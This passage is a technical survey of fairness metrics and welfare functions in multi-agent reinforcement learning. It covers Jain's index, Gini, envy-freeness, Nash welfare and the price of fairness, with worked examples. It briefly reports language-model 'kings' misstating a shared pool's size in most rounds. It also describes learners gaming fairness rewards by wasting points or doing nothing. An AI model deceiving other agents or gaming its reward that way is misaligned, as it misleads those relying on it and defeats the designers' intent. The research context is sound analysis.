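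J = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n · (x₁² + … + xₙ²)).

Its range is 1/n to 1.

| Policy | Gini coefficient | Coefficient of variation | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 0.241 | 0.476 | 0.815 |
| R | 0.204 | 0.414 | 0.854 |

Jain's index and the coefficient of variation carry the same information. Dividing the top and bottom of J by n² turns it into the squared mean divided by the mean of the squares. The mean of the squares equals the squared mean plus the variance, so

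J = 1 / (1 + CV²).

Q has a coefficient of variation of 0.476, so Jain's index is 1/(1 + 0.476²) = 0.815. Reporting both therefore adds no information. The formula assumes that the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by n. Some software divides by n − 1, which would give Q a coefficient of variation of 0.583.

The Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation can rank the same allocations differently. The returns (7, 7, 22) and (4, 12, 20) have the same total, but (7, 7, 22) has the lower Gini coefficient (0.278 against 0.296) and the higher coefficient of variation (0.589 against 0.544). The coefficient of variation squares each deviation from the mean, which gives the agent with 22 a large weight. In the data on twelve countries, the two measures ranked 10 of the 66 pairs differently.

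Jain and Chiu, in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*, say that an index of 0.10 means an allocation is unfair to 90% of users. This is exact if a tenth of the users share everything equally and the rest get nothing. In an example by Mendez and Kampik, three of four users get 20 units of bandwidth each and the fourth gets none, so the index is 0.75. This interpretation is only approximate for other distributions, so Q's index of 0.815 does not identify any group of agents that Q treats unfairly.

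The result also depends on which quantities go into the formula. *A Mood Value for Fair Resource Allocations* (2017) applies Jain's index to the fraction of its demand that each user receives, and points out that the index is then highest when everyone receives the same fraction, whether or not that suits the problem. On the link with demands of 2, 4 and 10, progressive filling gave (2, 4, 4), while dividing the 10 units in proportion to demand would give (1.25, 2.5, 6.25). Calculated from the amounts received, Jain's index is 0.93 for progressive filling and 0.71 for the proportional division. Calculated from the fractions of demand, it is 0.89 for progressive filling and 1 for the proportional division.

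Offsets and negative returns also affect these measures. For the returns (−4, 3, 4), Jain's index is 0.07, below the minimum of one third that holds for three nonnegative returns.

### The generalized Gini welfare function

An inequality measure alone isn't enough to choose between policies, because it doesn't reflect how much there is to share. A simple remedy is to multiply the mean by one minus the Gini coefficient. The economist Marcelo Neri credits this formula to Amartya Sen, who proposed it in 1976. The formula gives 6 for P, 9.11 for Q and 9.56 for R.

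The product has a simple meaning. Pick an agent at random, then pick again at random, possibly getting the same one, and write down the lower of the two returns. The average of that number is the mean times (1 − G). With three agents there are nine equally likely draws. The worst-off agent's return is the lower one in five of them, the middle agent's in three, and the best-off agent's only when both picks land on that agent. For Q this gives

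(5 · 7 + 3 · 9 + 1 · 20) / 9 = 82/9 = 9.11.

The product is therefore a weighted sum of the sorted returns, with weights 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. In general the weights are the odd numbers from 2n − 1 down to 1, each divided by n².

Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, introduced the family to which this belongs. The generalized Gini welfare function is

W(x) = w₁·x₍₁₎ + w₂·x₍₂₎ + … + wₙ·x₍ₙ₎,

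where x₍₁₎ is the lowest return, x₍₂₎ the next lowest and so on. The weights are positive, get strictly smaller towards the best-off agent and add up to 1. The average and the minimum are its two limits. Equal weights give the average, and Mandal and Gan note that putting all the weight on the worst-off agent gives the max-min objective.

| Weights, worst-off agent first | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
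| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (average) | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 5/9, 3/9, 1/9 (Gini) | 6 | 9.11 | 9.56 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 6 | 8.7 | 8.1 |
| 1, 0, 0 (minimum) | 6 | 7 | 5 |

The ranking of Q and R reverses once the weights favour the worst-off agent strongly enough, because their Lorenz curves cross. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the function as a weighted sum in Lorenz space, which means it can be computed from the running totals of the sorted returns. These are 7, 16 and 36 for Q, and 5, 20 and 36 for R. The weight on each running total is the drop from one original weight to the next, here 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9, and the results are again 82/9 and 86/9. If one policy's running totals were at least as high at every point, it would rank at least as high under any set of decreasing weights. Here Q is ahead at the first point and R at the second, so their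 ranking depends on the weights the designer chooses.

### Why training uses the welfare function

The 2020 paper sets three conditions for a fair solution: it should be Pareto efficient, it should not depend on which user is which, and a Pigou-Dalton transfer should improve it. Total utility fails only the third condition, and the Gini coefficient fails only the first. The generalized Gini welfare function meets all three, and *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it as the "canonical choice" among the functions that do.

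The Gini coefficient's failure on efficiency is harmful in training because a learner can lower the coefficient by making the best-off agent worse off. Suppose C, which earns 20 under Q, wasted 11 of its points. The returns would be (7, 9, 9), and the coefficient would fall from 0.241 to 0.053, with no benefit to A or B. A learner trained only to reduce the coefficient would be rewarded for this waste. The welfare function with the Gini weights would fall from 9.11 to 7.89, so training to maximize it would discourage the waste.

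The welfare function also removes the problem with offsets. Its weights add up to 1, so giving every agent 10 extra points raises every policy's score by 10 and doesn't change the ranking. It also works with negative returns, so (−4, 3, 4) scores −0.78. If all returns are zero, as they may be at the start of training, the welfare function is zero, while the Gini coefficient is zero divided by zero. The ranking still depends on the scale the designer chooses for each agent.

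The function is also easier to optimise. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that it equals the smallest weighted sum that can be formed by assigning the weights to the agents in different orders. For Q there are six orders. Giving A the largest weight and C the smallest produces 9.11, the reverse produces 14.89, and the other four fall in between. Each sum is an ordinary weighted reward, which standard algorithms can handle. Because the function is the smallest of these sums, it is concave, like the minimum, and a policy that maximises it also maximises some fixed weighted sum. As in the example by Park and colleagues, that policy may have to mix several others at random.

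The function's weights are constant as long as the agents' ranking stays the same, so the learning signal is simple. Under Q, an improvement in A's return counts five times as much as the same improvement in C's. When two agents change places in the ranking, they swap weights. *Towards Fair and Efficient Policy Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) uses this function to train agents that each learn their own policy.

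Researchers who train on the welfare function usually also report a measure of spread, because a better welfare score does not always come with a lower spread. In one test in the 2026 paper by Siddique and colleagues, an agent gathers gold, gems and stones on a small grid, and the three materials stand in for the users. Two of the rival methods had a low coefficient of variation but collected little of any material. Among the new methods, the one with the best welfare score had a higher coefficient of variation than the others, because it collected more overall, especially of the material it already had most of.

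## Where the three criteria disagree and what they cost in efficiency

The three measures give three different verdicts on the week of machine time:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns of A, B and C | 6, 6, 6 | 7, 9, 20 | 5, 15, 16 |
| Total return | 18 | 36 | 36 |
| Lowest return | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.241 | 0.204 |
| Envious agents | A, B and C | none | A |

The policies rank Q, P, R by lowest return and P, R, Q by Gini coefficient. Q is the only envy-free policy, but it is also the most unequal.

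Q and R have the same total, but the gap between the best-off and worst-off agents is 13 under Q and 11 under R, so R has the lower Gini coefficient. R also takes two points from A, already the worst-off agent, so the lowest return falls and A now envies both of the others. P has a higher lowest return and a lower Gini coefficient than R, but it leaves three agents envious, while R leaves only one.

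### Levelling down

The Gini coefficient rates P as more equal than Q, although every agent gets a higher return under Q. Q adds 18 points to the total, and C gets 14 of them. The coefficient depends only on each agent's share of the total, and A's share falls from 33% to 19% even though its return rises from 6 to 7.

Philosophers call an increase in equality "levelling down" when some people lose and nobody gains. Derek Parfit made levelling down a well-known objection to valuing equality for its own sake, since anyone who does must admit that P is better than Q in at least one respect. A common reply is that equality is one value among several, so Q can still be better overall. An auditor can likewise use the Gini coefficient only to compare policies when neither Pareto-dominates the other.

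Aleksandrov, Ge and Walsh (2019), in *Fair Division Minimizing Inequality*, give an example with three people at a car hire office:

| Value of each car to | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Skoda | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Renault | 1 | 8 | 18 |

If Alice takes the Skoda, Bob the Renault and Carol the Toyota, everyone gets 8 points. If Alice takes the Renault, Bob the Toyota and Carol the Skoda, everyone gets their least favourite car and 1 point. The Gini coefficient is 0 in both cases.

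Giving Carol the Renault, Bob the Skoda and Alice the Toyota produces the highest total, 28, and the least envy. Aleksandrov and colleagues also call this allocation best for the worst-off person, but that is a mistake, because Alice gets only 3 points and the equal division gives everyone 8. The equal division has the highest possible minimum and a Gini coefficient of 0, but Carol envies Bob by 10 points.

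### Equal returns from unequal bundles

A single divisible good makes the conflict sharper. Suppose A and B divide eleven units, and each unit is worth 0.1 to A and 1 to B:

| Division | Units for A and B | Returns | Gini coefficient | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min fair | 10 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | B envies A by 9 |
| Equal split | 5.5 and 5.5 | 0.55 and 5.5 | 0.409 | none |

Both agents always want more units, so whichever has fewer envies the other, and the equal split is the only envy-free way to hand out all eleven units. Its lowest return is nearly half that of the max-min division, and its Gini coefficient is much higher.

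If A's designer had multiplied its rewards by ten, a unit would be worth 1 to both agents. The equal split would then give each agent 5.5 points and be max-min fair, perfectly equal and envy-free. The lowest return and the Gini coefficient both require rewards that are comparable between agents, while envy-freeness does not. Whether the ten-to-one division is reasonable therefore depends on why A's reward is 0.1 per unit. If A needs ten units for a job that B does with one, and the jobs matter equally, an operator might well want that division. If the two designers simply chose different scales, the division is only a result of that choice.

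### Making rewards comparable

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) distinguishes the same two situations. Some utilities only represent a person's preferences among the options, so an allocator may rescale them freely. Others measure quantities that matter in themselves, such as years of healthy life after a transplant, minutes of flight delay or money, and rescaling them would discard information.

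For utilities of the first kind, there are several ways to normalise. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Sandomirskiy (2019), in *On the fair division of a random object*, divide each person's utility by its average, which makes it possible to say that an object is worth 40% more than usual to Ann but only 20% more to Bob. Another option is to set each person's worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. In the week of machine time, an auditor could divide each return by that agent's value for the whole week:

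| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest share of own maximum | 25% (C) | 39% (A) | 28% (A) |
| Gini coefficient of the shares | 0.064 | 0.179 | 0.175 |
| Envious agents | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Ranked by lowest return, P drops from second place to last. The order by Gini coefficient is the same as before, but Q and R are now almost tied. The result of the envy check is unchanged.

Envy-freeness loses this advantage when it is measured as total envy across agents. In another example by Aleksandrov and colleagues, the first agent values three items at 1 each, while the other two agents both value them at 8, 4 and 4. Total envy is lowest, at 3, when one of those two agents takes the 8 and the other takes both 4s, leaving the first agent with nothing. Giving each agent one item produces a total envy of at least 4. If each agent's values were scaled to add up to 1, giving each agent one item would produce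 a total envy of as little as 0.25, compared with 1 for leaving the first agent with nothing.

Comparability also matters if agents start from unequal positions. *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (Boehmer and Kreisel, 2026) adds each agent's starting utility to the value of its bundle before checking for envy, because some programmes, such as medical aid, aim for equal outcomes. Suppose D starts at 0 and values each of four identical items at 1, while E starts at 10 and values each item at 10. E's head start is worth ten items by D's values but only one by E's. No division of the four items satisfies both agents, even if the check ignores one item from the envied bundle. Ordinary envy-freeness up to one item (EF1) is always possible with additive values, but the paper shows that an allocation satisfying the version with starting utilities may not exist, and that deciding whether one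 exists is computationally hard.

### The price of fairness

Airlines and regulators have had good methods for minimising the total cost of flight delays for decades, but most of the proposals remain unused. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, blame this on the proposals' neglect of fairness, since some airlines would lose by them. They define the price of fairness as

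(highest possible total − total under the fair rule) / highest possible total.

A network with two links, each with a capacity of 1, shows how fairness can reduce efficiency. One long flow crosses both links, and two short flows each use a different link. If the long flow gets x, each short flow can get 1 − x, so the total is x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − x. Each unit given to the long flow takes two units from the short flows combined, which lowers the total by one.

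| Rule | Long flow | Each short flow | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0% |
| Proportional fairness | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 | 16.7% |
| Max-min fairness | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 25% |

Proportional fairness maximises the product of the three rates, x(1 − x)², which peaks at x = 1/3. Requiring envy-freeness doesn't reduce efficiency here. Even when the long flow gets no capacity, it doesn't envy the short flows, because capacity on only one link is useless to it.

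Bertsimas and colleagues proved how large the price can get with n agents. It is at most

- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness;
- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min fairness.

For three agents, the max-min bound is 1 − 12/16 = 25%, which equals the network's loss. The bound for proportional fairness is 17.9%, slightly more than the network's loss of 16.7%. Cao and colleagues later found the exact maximum for proportional fairness, which is 16.7% for three agents.

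| Agents | Proportional, 2011 bound | Proportional, exact maximum | Max-min, exact maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 16.7% | 25% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 30% | 44.4% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 46.7% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81% | 81% | 96.1% |

To prove the max-min bound, we scale the returns so that each agent could get 1 if the allocator ignored the others, and let φ be the highest scaled return that all agents can reach together.

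1. The max-min total is at least nφ.
2. If the set of achievable returns is convex, there are weights adding up to 1 for which no achievable weighted sum exceeds φ. No weight is larger than φ, because each agent could reach 1 alone.
3. The weighted shortfall from 1 is therefore at least 1 − φ. As no weight exceeds φ, the plain shortfall is at least (1 − φ)/φ, so the highest total is at most n + 1 − 1/φ.
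4. The ratio of nφ to n + 1 − 1/φ is smallest when φ = 2/(n + 1), where it equals 4n/(n + 1)².

In the network, φ is 1/2, which is the worst value for three agents.

The proof assumes that the set of achievable returns is convex, so any weighted average of two achievable return vectors is also achievable. Learned policies satisfy this for expected returns, because a designer can pick between two joint policies at random before each episode. Without randomisation, max-min fairness can lose close to 100% of the total return, even with two agents. Suppose an allocator can give everything to either agent, who then earns 1, or split it so that each earns 0.01. The max-min split loses 98% of the total. If a coin flip decides which agent gets everything, each has an expected return of 0.5 and the total is still 1.

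The figures in the table also assume that every agent has the same maximum return. When the maximums differ, Bertsimas and colleagues apply max-min fairness to each agent's fraction of its own maximum. In the eleven-unit example, this gives an equal split, which loses 45% of the best total of 11, within their bound of 51% for this case. Applying max-min fairness to the raw returns loses 82%, and if a unit were worth only 0.01 to A, the loss would be 98%. The bound therefore doesn't apply when a designer trains agents to raise the lowest raw return.

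These bounds describe worst cases, and typical losses can be much smaller. Bogomolnaia and colleagues studied rules that guarantee each agent its proportional share in expectation. In the worst case, the ratio of the highest possible total value to the total under these rules grows with the number of agents. When the agents' values are independent and uniformly distributed, this ratio is only about 1.32, a loss of roughly a quarter, however many agents there are.

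### What envy-freeness costs

In *The efficiency of fair division*, Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues define the price of fairness as the highest total value of any allocation divided by the highest total value of any fair allocation. They assume that each agent's values for all the goods sum to 1. For two agents and divisible goods, the maximum price of envy-freeness is 8 − 4√3, or about 1.072, which is a loss of 6.7% of the highest total value.

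In the worst case, D values the day hours on a machine at 1 and the night hours at 0, while E values the day at 0.732 and the night at 0.268. Giving D the day and E the night produces the highest total, 1.268, but E envies D. To stop envying D, E needs half of its total value, so it must get the night and about 32% of the day. D then earns 0.683 and E earns 0.5, so the total falls to 1.183.

The efficiency loss from envy-freeness grows with the number of agents. Suppose nine agents share three machines. Three specialists each value only their own machine, at 1, and six generalists value every machine at 1/3. The total value is highest, at 3, when each specialist gets its own machine. Envy-freeness guarantees every agent at least its proportional share, 1/9 of the value it places on all three machines, so each generalist needs a third of a machine. The generalists together take two machines,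 which leaves one for the specialists, and the total drops to 5/3, a loss of 44%.

For indivisible items, Caragiannis and colleagues show that the price ratio can grow in proportion to n. They count only cases where an envy-free allocation exists, which excludes even the simple case of two agents who want one item. *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (Bei, Lu and colleagues, 2019) avoids this gap by studying conditions that an allocator can always meet, such as EF1. It uses a version of the case with specialists and generalists to prove that the price of EF1 can grow at least as fast as √n. *Optimal Bounds on the Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (Barman, Bhaskar and Shah, 2020) proves that the price of EF1 never grows faster than √n.

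For two agents, the best EF1 allocation loses at most about 13% of total welfare, but the best allocation under the stricter envy-freeness up to any item (EFX) can lose a third. *The Cost of EFX* (2026) examines cases with only a few more items than agents. It shows that requiring EFX can make welfare far worse by some measures, while by others the loss stays within a constant factor, and for Nash welfare it vanishes as the number of agents grows. EF1 can also reduce the worst-off agent's welfare, and *Egalitarian Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (Celine, Dzulfikar and Koswara, 2024) bounds this loss.

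Each of these prices compares the highest possible total with the total under the best fair allocation, but a scheduler may pick a much worse fair allocation. Suppose D wants only slot 1, E wants only slot 2, and each gets the other's slot. Both earn nothing, yet the allocation is EF1 because each envied bundle contains a single item, and removing it ends the envy. Bei and colleagues call the loss in the worst fair allocation the strong price of fairness. It is unbounded for EF1, so passing an EF1 check is not evidence of efficiency.

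### Minimising the Gini coefficient

Aleksandrov and colleagues also studied allocating indivisible items to minimize the Gini coefficient. If each item is worth the same to every agent, an allocation is envy-free exactly when its Gini coefficient is 0, and any allocation with the lowest possible coefficient is Pareto efficient because every allocation has the same total value.

The criteria can conflict when agents value items differently. Suppose the first of two agents values two items at 1 and 2, and the second values them at 3 and 1. The envy-free allocation gives returns of 2 and 3. The allocation with the lowest Gini coefficient gives each agent the item the other prefers, so both get 1 and both would gain from a swap. There is no limit to how many times larger the best total return can be than the total under the lowest-Gini allocation. If the first agent values the items at 0.01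 and 0.99 and the second at 1.99 and 0.01, the lowest-Gini allocation has a total of 0.02, and the best total is 2.98.

Finding the allocation with the lowest Gini coefficient is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This is true even for two agents with identical values, because deciding whether they can have equal returns amounts to deciding whether a list of numbers splits into two groups with the same sum.

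Aleksandrov and colleagues therefore tested simpler rules that hand out items one at a time. Each item goes to an agent with a positive value for it, chosen to keep some index as low as possible. They compared three indices:

- the Gini coefficient;
- an envy index, which is total envy divided by the sum of all agents' values for all bundles;
- a "subjective" Gini index, which compares each agent's value for its own bundle with its values for the others' bundles.

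The subjective index is flawed because it counts an agent's preference for its own bundle as inequality. In one of the paper's examples, the index is lower when three agents each get their second choice, worth 5, than when each gets its first choice, worth 9.

The experiments used five agents, 10 to 100 items and random values. With 100 items, the Gini rule produced a coefficient almost 50% lower than the other two rules did. The envy rule left almost no envy and reached about 70% of the best possible total, twice as much as the Gini rule. The worst-off agent received about 95% of the best possible minimum under the envy rule and roughly 52% under the Gini rule. Aleksandrov and colleagues suggest that the Gini rule often gives items to agents who value them little, so returns are similar but low. The gap between the rules could be smaller when agents want the same items, because independent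 random values give an allocator many chances to match items to the agents who want them.

### Nash welfare as a compromise

Maximising Nash welfare, the product of the agents' returns, avoids several of these problems. The product is 216 for P, 1,260 for Q and 1,200 for R. A Pareto improvement always raises a product of positive returns, so levelling down can't make P the best policy. Rescaling one agent's rewards multiplies every product by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking. With the eleven units, the product is highest at the equal split.

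For divisible goods with additive values, the allocation with the highest product is also envy-free. To see why, take a small piece z of agent j's bundle. Moving z to agent i would raise i's return by the fraction vᵢ(z)/vᵢ(Xᵢ) and lower j's by vⱼ(z)/vⱼ(Xⱼ). If the product is already as high as possible, the gain can't exceed the loss. Adding this up over all of j's bundle gives

vᵢ(Xⱼ)/vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≤ vⱼ(Xⱼ)/vⱼ(Xⱼ) = 1,

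so agent i values j's bundle no more than its own.

Maximizing the product of utilities is equivalent to proportional fairness, since the allocation with the highest product also has the highest sum of logarithms. The bounds on efficiency loss under proportional fairness therefore also limit the loss that envy-freeness requires. With nine agents the limit is 44%, which equals the loss in the case with three machines. In the worst case, this rule loses less efficiency than max-min fairness, but it protects the worst-off agent less. For example, agent A gets 0.55 from the equal split of eleven units and 1 from the max-min division.

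When items are indivisible, maximizing the product of utilities guarantees only EF1 and Pareto efficiency, and Bei and colleagues show that its price of fairness can grow in proportion to n. The strong price of fairness, which is based on the worst product-maximizing allocation, grows at the same rate, so even that allocation has some guaranteed efficiency, which EF1 alone doesn't provide. Finding a product-maximizing allocation is also computationally hard.

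Nash welfare also requires a meaningful zero. If every agent got 10 extra points, the products would be 9,690 for Q and 9,750 for R, so R would overtake Q although the hours had not changed. The product also does not work for negative returns, because multiplying two of them gives a positive number.

When agents compete directly, as in the grid with one resource, a designer can still maximise the product of their returns. But the proof that this produces an envy-free allocation relies on moving pieces of one agent's bundle to another, so it does not apply to the grid, where agents have no bundles.

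## Measurements of inequality among learning agents

The measures also disagree in experiments with trained agents. Researchers have measured inequality among self-interested agents that draw on a common resource, among teammates that learn to share, and among the recipients of what learned allocators distribute.

### Self-interested agents and a common resource

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Leibo and colleagues let twelve agents pick apples on a grid. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. The agents can fire a beam that removes a rival from the game for a while. Each agent learns separately to collect as many apples as it can.

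Perolat and colleagues reported four measures for the group: total return, how late in the episode the agents were still collecting, how rarely they used the beam, and equality. They defined equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' returns, and later experiments have often copied this definition. With twelve agents, the lowest possible equality is 1/12, which occurs when one agent collects everything.

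The agents first learned to pick apples quickly, which emptied the grid. Later they learned to drive rivals away with the beam, and more apples survived. Where walls made a patch easy to guard, some agents shut the others out, so the apples lasted longer but equality fell.

Xu and colleagues tested their α-fair training on two similar games with episodes of 500 steps. Common Harvest has the same regrowth problem. In CleanUp, apples grow only while a river is fairly clean, and an agent earns nothing for cleaning it. They compared their method with the same algorithms trained on the plain total and with an earlier method by the same group, which trains on proportional fairness.

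In Common Harvest, α-fair training slightly raised the number of apples and lowered the Gini coefficient. The group's earlier method did about as well. In CleanUp, the gain in apples was minimal, and the earlier method beat both new algorithms.

These differences are weak evidence. Xu and colleagues plot learning curves but give no table of final values, and the shaded bands show the minimum and maximum over a moving window of 100 points, not the spread between independent runs. Their list of environment settings also omits the number of agents, which readers need to interpret a Gini coefficient.

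In CleanUp, the Gini coefficient also omits the work of cleaning. The agents settled at roughly 200 cleaning actions per episode, but the coefficient is computed from returns, which count only apples. If one agent did all the cleaning, another did none, and both collected 50 apples, the coefficient would show no inequality between them.

### Language models with a boss or a king

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, replaced the trained policies with language models and gave one of them more power. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. In each round an agent takes a multiple of $3, up to $30. Whatever is left then doubles, up to a maximum of $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. An agent's payoff for the round is

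(dollars taken)/3 + (dollars left in the pool)/4.

An agent that takes another $3 gains 1 point, but all four agents, including the taker, lose 0.75 points each. If everyone takes $15, each gets 5 + 15 = 20 points and the pool fully recovers. Eleven such rounds, followed by a last round in which everyone takes $30, give a total of 920 points. The model Llama-3.3-70B earned exactly this total when all four agents had equal power.

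In the boss game, one agent moves last, after seeing what the others took. In the king game, the last agent can also take everything that remains. A fourth version lets the king announce the size of the pool to the others, and kings announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. This table gives the average change from the equal-power game across six models, with five runs per model in each game:

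| | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of payoffs (1 minus Gini) | −4.1% | −11.0% | −20.5% |
| Total payoff | −32.3% | −68.4% | −73.0% |
| Runs that lasted all twelve rounds | −53.3% | −76.7% | −86.7% |

Equality fell much less than the other measures. The clearest case is GPT-5, whose agents scored 1.000 for equality and earned 925 points in total when they had equal power. In the king game, they scored 0.952 for equality but earned 185 points and emptied the pool in every run. GPT-4o's agents had nearly the same equality in the king game, 0.960, but earned 953 points and never emptied the pool.

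GPT-5's king didn't benefit either. If the three weaker agents earned the same as one another, an equality of 0.952 and a total of 185 mean the king earned about 55 points and the others about 43 each. With equal power, all four had about 231.

The scale also makes a large gap look small. Suppose the three weaker agents take $15 each and the king takes $72 of the remaining $75. The king then earns 24.75 points and the others earn 5.75 each, for a total of 42 and an equality score of 0.66. These are close to the 42 and 0.653 that Borah reports for GPT-4o-mini, whose pool collapsed in the first round. The king earns more than four times as much as any other agent, but with four agents the score can't fall below 0.25. Correcting the coefficient for team size lowers the score to 0.55.

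When Borah repeated the king game with neutral labels, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini behaved much differently. This suggests that the rules of the game caused the inequality, rather than the models acting out the word "king".

### Teams trained to share

FEN is the method that Jiang and Lu developed for sharing the single resource on their grid. Its reward for agent i is

(ū/c) / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|),

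where uᵢ is the agent's average reward so far, ū is the average across all agents, c is a scaling constant and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. With c = 1, ε = 0.1 and ū = 0.2, an agent exactly at the average gets 2. An agent with twice the average gets only 0.18, and so does an agent with nothing.

The agents estimate ū by repeatedly exchanging their figures with neighbours. Each agent has several sub-policies, one of which pursues the resource, and a controller that chooses among them every few steps. An agent that already has more than the average can then switch to a sub-policy that moves it out of the way.

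Xu and colleagues object that such a reward depends on what the agents collected earlier, so the same action in the same situation can earn different amounts. This breaks an assumption of the Markov game that convergence proofs rely on.

Zimmer and colleagues' method, SOTO, avoids the special reward by training directly on a welfare function, such as the generalized Gini function or the α-fair sum. Each agent has one network that learns to raise its own return and another that learns to raise the group's welfare, partly using the first network's output. Training concentrates on the agent's own return at first and gradually shifts towards the group's welfare, because an agent that hasn't learned to collect anything has nothing to share. Zimmer and colleagues reported that SOTO did much better than earlier methods on both efficiency and equity.

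### Allocators trained on fairness

FEN and SOTO were the rivals when Kumar and Yeoh (2026), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-agent Systems with Distributed-Evaluation, Centralized-Allocation*, trained a system with a central arbitrator. Their method, DECAF, maximises

(1 − β) · total return + β · fairness,

where β is between 0 and 1. The fairness score can be the negative of the variance, the α-fair sum, the generalized Gini function or the lowest return. The main experiments used variance.

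After every allocation, the agents split the change in the fairness score equally as an extra reward. Suppose two agents have 4 and 2 points, so the variance is 1. If the next point goes to the poorer agent, the variance falls to 0.25 and each agent gets a fairness reward of 0.375. If it goes to the richer agent, the variance rises to 2.25 and each gets −0.625. Training is harder when the fairness score is the lowest return, because that score changes only when the worst-off agent improves. Kumar and Yeoh therefore give most of the fairness reward to the agents with the lowest return.

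DECAF comes in three versions. Joint training learns one estimate for a fixed β. Split training learns separate estimates of return and fairness, so an operator can change β later. The fair-only version adds a fairness estimate to an existing model of the agents' returns. The table shows some results for three environments. In "one job", four agents compete for a single job over 100 steps. "Job on a grid" adds movement. In "growth", ten agents collect resources that make them larger and faster, and four of them start with an advantage.

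| Environment | Method | Total | Lowest return | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One job | DECAF, split | 95.8 | 22.2 | 2.5 |
| One job | FEN | 99.9 | 0 | 1,840 |
| One job | SOTO, generalized Gini | 90.9 | 10.6 | 422 |
| Job on a grid | DECAF, split | 88.6 | 18.1 | 13.4 |
| Job on a grid | DECAF, fair-only | 61.7 | 13.1 | 4.6 |
| Job on a grid | SOTO, generalized Gini | 80.6 | 4.9 | 242 |
| Job on a grid | SOTO, α-fair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
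| Growth | DECAF, joint | 140 | 3.6 | 27.0 |
| Growth | DECAF, split | 108.1 | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| Growth | DECAF, fair-only | 85.5 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Growth | SOTO, generalized Gini | 43.0 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

When there is only one job, an agent that keeps it throughout earns 100 points, and every handover wastes a step. DECAF's split version came within about 4% of that total and gave every agent close to a quarter of the points. FEN had a total of 99.9 and a lowest return of 0, which means that one agent held the job almost throughout.

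Job on a grid shows that a team can score better on a measure of spread while earning less. The α-fair version of SOTO has a variance of 0 because it collected nothing. DECAF's fair-only version has a lower variance than the split version, but its average agent earned only 15.4 points, less than the 18.1 earned by the split version's worst-off agent. The coefficient of variation, calculated from the reported averages, is also lower for the fair-only version, at about 0.14 against 0.17 for the split version. In the growth environment, SOTO has a lower variance than DECAF's fair-only version, although SOTO's average agent earned 4.3 points and the fair-only version's worst-off agent earned 5.1.

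Kumar and Yeoh ran into the same problem in training. If all agents start at zero, the distribution is perfectly equal, so the first point anyone earns brings a penalty. A learner can avoid the penalty by doing nothing. Kumar and Yeoh therefore start each episode with small random amounts in the agents' accounts.

The choice of measured quantity makes a large difference in a simpler environment, where five agents compete for one unit of a resource at each of 100 steps. A unit is worth 0.2 points to agent 1, 0.4 to agent 2, and so on up to 1 for agent 5, so the highest possible total is 100, with every unit going to agent 5. Kumar and Yeoh measured fairness by the share of units each agent received. Equal shares give a total of 60, and DECAF's joint version reached 58.3, with 16% of the units going to the agent that received the fewest. Equalizing points instead would require giving agent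 1 about 44 units and agent 5 about 9, for a total of only 44.

The comparison with FEN and SOTO is not quite fair to either. Both methods assume that agents act on their own, so Kumar and Yeoh had to adapt them to an arbitrator, either by treating the agents' action probabilities as value estimates or by letting the agents choose one after another in random order. In *DECAF*, an earlier version of the work, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) also point out that FEN settles clashes first come, first served and needs the agents to communicate. FEN's worst-off agent got 18% of the time in Jiang and Lu's grid and none here, which probably reflects the change of setting more than a flaw in the original result. Kumar and Yeoh also chose each version's β with a formula that puts a weight of 0.9 on variance, so the low variances are partly due to selection. DECAF's lead on the lowest return is more convincing,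 because neither training nor selection used that measure.

### Adjusting an allocator without retraining

Kumar and Yeoh's other method, GIFF, keeps the agents' existing value estimates and corrects them just before the arbitrator chooses. For each agent and action, it calculates how much the fairness score would rise if that agent received the benefit, then subtracts the average rise if one of the other agents who could take the same action received it instead. A negative result means that giving the benefit to another of these agents would, on average, improve fairness more, and GIFF lowers the action's value accordingly.

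Kumar and Yeoh tested the correction on the environment with one job and four agents:

| Strategy | Returns | Total | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent keeps the job | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 100 | 0.75 |
| Hand over after every point | 12.5 each | 50 | 0 |
| Four long turns | 24 each | 96 | 0 |

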